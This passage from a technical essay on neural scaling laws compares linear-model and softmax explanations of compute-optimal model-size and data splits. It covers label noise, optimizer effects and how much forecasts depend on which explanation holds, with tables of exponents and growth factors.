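| SGD | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.341 |

With Adam, the scores grow faster but the direction hardly improves, so no single power law describes a run. A higher learning rate reduces the first part of the loss and increases the second. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each number of samples, the two optimizers had the same exponent. In all seven cases, twice the first exponent plus the second was about 1, which gives an exponent of one third for the tuned loss.

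The student is the same size as the teacher in these experiments, so there is no model-size term. The experiments therefore support only q = 1/3 and cannot, on their own, show how to split the compute budget.

### Telling the two accounts apart

A linear model with a = 1 and b = 4/3 has the same exponents: p = q = 1/3, M ~ C^(1/2), and an excess loss of C^(-1/6). Searching for the best model size on ordinary text therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, though other experiments could.

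In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph that has about 8,000 nodes and contains no power laws. The loss still followed power laws in model size and data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. They also trained on text generated by simpler and simpler language models, down to one that predicts each token from only the previous token. The model-size exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

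Neither account fits well here. Under a universal law, the model-size exponent should not change with the data, but it does, and the data exponents are well above one third. The data exponent is steady across kinds of text, though, as a mechanism like softmax would produce. The graph result does not refute the linear theory, which requires a power law in the kernel's eigenvalues. A ReLU network has one, with a = 2, even when the inputs are evenly spread on a circle. The transformer's eigenvalues can't be determined from the graph alone.

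Barkeshli and colleagues fit a separate floor for each model size and each amount of data, so their exponents are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's. They warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be.

A second test is how M and N interact. In the simplest linear model, which learns the M strongest directions unmixed, a direction that neither M nor N can reach counts once in the loss, not twice. The loss is therefore smaller than the sum of the two terms, and the mixed derivative is negative, as *Skaling* found. In this model, the interaction at the best split stays a fixed share of the excess loss at any budget, whereas *Neural Scaling Universality* treats interactions as corrections that fade with scale. From the slopes in *Skaling*, the interaction falls roughly as C^(-0.10) along a constant ratio, and the benefit of a larger model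 as C^(-0.09). The interaction therefore does not seem to be fading relative to that benefit, which mildly supports the linear account, though the slopes are rough and cover one set of runs.

Training small models for far too long would also be informative. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) analyses a network restricted to its first M directions and finds that the training-time term follows a power law only until training reaches the last of those directions. The term then falls exponentially, and more data soon stops helping. The softmax mechanism, by contrast, would keep producing slow gains as long as the model's probabilities are less peaked than the real ones.

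The most direct test is to measure a and b from the tangent kernel of a language model, as Bordelon and colleagues did for an image network. If a were near 2, as it was for the image network, the linear theory would predict M ~ C^0.33, and its agreement with Chinchilla at a = 1 would be a coincidence.

Both accounts could also be right at different stages of training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the loss exponent to two measurable properties of text. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports that the predicted data exponent, 0.14 to 0.19, matches the early part of language-model training. Later in training, when the model's probabilities become peaked, the loss falls faster.

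### How much the differences from the linear model matter

The randomness of text is a serious problem for the linear account, though it is usually neglected. Several words can often come next, so the targets contain noise, and all three fits in the first table have b above a, the case in which label noise slows learning. Even with the best learning-rate schedule, noise limits q to p/(1+p), which is about 0.25 for these fits. The measured values are all higher, at 0.28, 0.37 and 0.31.

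Experiments on repeated text also suggest that noise is not yet the limiting factor. Language models learn about as much from the first few repeats as from new text, whereas in the theory, extra passes over the data should not improve the loss exponent when b is above a and the targets are noisy. Cross-entropy may be part of the reason, since a token that the best possible predictor is nearly sure of carries almost no noise.

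If label noise does come to dominate the loss at larger budgets, the square-root rule must stop holding. In a model that uses all its directions, the loss from label noise is proportional to M/N, so at a constant 20 tokens per parameter it does not shrink as compute grows. For b = 4/3, the best split would become M ~ C^0.43, and the best number of tokens per parameter would rise about 2.7-fold for every 1,000-fold increase in compute.

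Adam looks like a smaller problem. The sign-based version has the same split as SGD for b below a + 1, and the tuned exponent was also the same in the softmax experiments. The two theories disagree about growing-memory momentum. It improves the exponent in the linear model with exact targets, and none of the seven optimizers Lee and colleagues tested used it.

Attention, the part of a transformer that chooses which earlier tokens to use, contains softmax functions of its own. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that each one adds another term with a time exponent of one third if it has to learn to focus sharply. The linear model has no equivalent.

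It is still unclear how learned features affect the split. Barkeshli and colleagues have preliminary evidence that maximal update parameterization, which sets initial weights and learning rates so that wide networks keep learning features, uses parameters more efficiently than the standard parameterization. They say this would make the best number of tokens per parameter depend on the compute budget.

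### What a forecaster can use

The theory cannot supply the numbers a forecast needs most. It leaves out the loss floor and determines the rest of the loss only up to constant factors. It also takes a and b as given, and for language models those values come from the same fits that the forecaster would extrapolate.

The theory can show how much the forecast depends on the explanation. The table starts from a model whose compute budget is split well between model size and training samples, then multiplies that budget by 1,000.

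| Assumption | Growth in M | Growth in N | Excess loss falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.21, b = 1.34 (published Chinchilla fit) | 23 | 44 | 2.9 |
| a = 1, b = 4/3, or the softmax account | 32 | 32 | 3.2 |
| a = 1, b = 4/3, limited by label noise | 19 | 52 | 2.7 |
| p = 0.35, q = 0.14 to 0.19 (language statistics) | 7 to 11 | 88 to 139 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

A slightly wrong split raises the loss only a little. If the softmax account is right and a developer follows M ~ C^0.57 instead, the excess loss after a 1,000-fold increase in compute is 1.3% higher than with the best split, and about 8% more compute would make up the difference. After a million-fold increase, making up the difference would take about 36% more. Someone who only wants to predict the loss can therefore mostly ignore the debate about ratios.

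A plain power law in compute, fitted separately at each ratio, predicts larger runs from smaller ones about as well as any other formula. *Skaling* held out the eight largest runs at each of 14 ratios in Farseer's data and predicted them from the smaller runs. The average error was 0.99% for the plain power law, 0.60% for the coupled formula and 2.34% for the additive formula. Near the best ratio, where developers would want to use these predictions, the error was 3.47% for the additive formula and 0.77% for the plain power law.

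The theories are more useful as a guide to when a power law might stop holding. In the softmax account, the trend should change once the model's probabilities are about as peaked as the real ones. In the linear account, the most likely cause of a change is label noise, and the first sign would be that training on repeated text stops helping. Forecasters can check for both in existing models, long before a compute budget 1,000 times larger is available.
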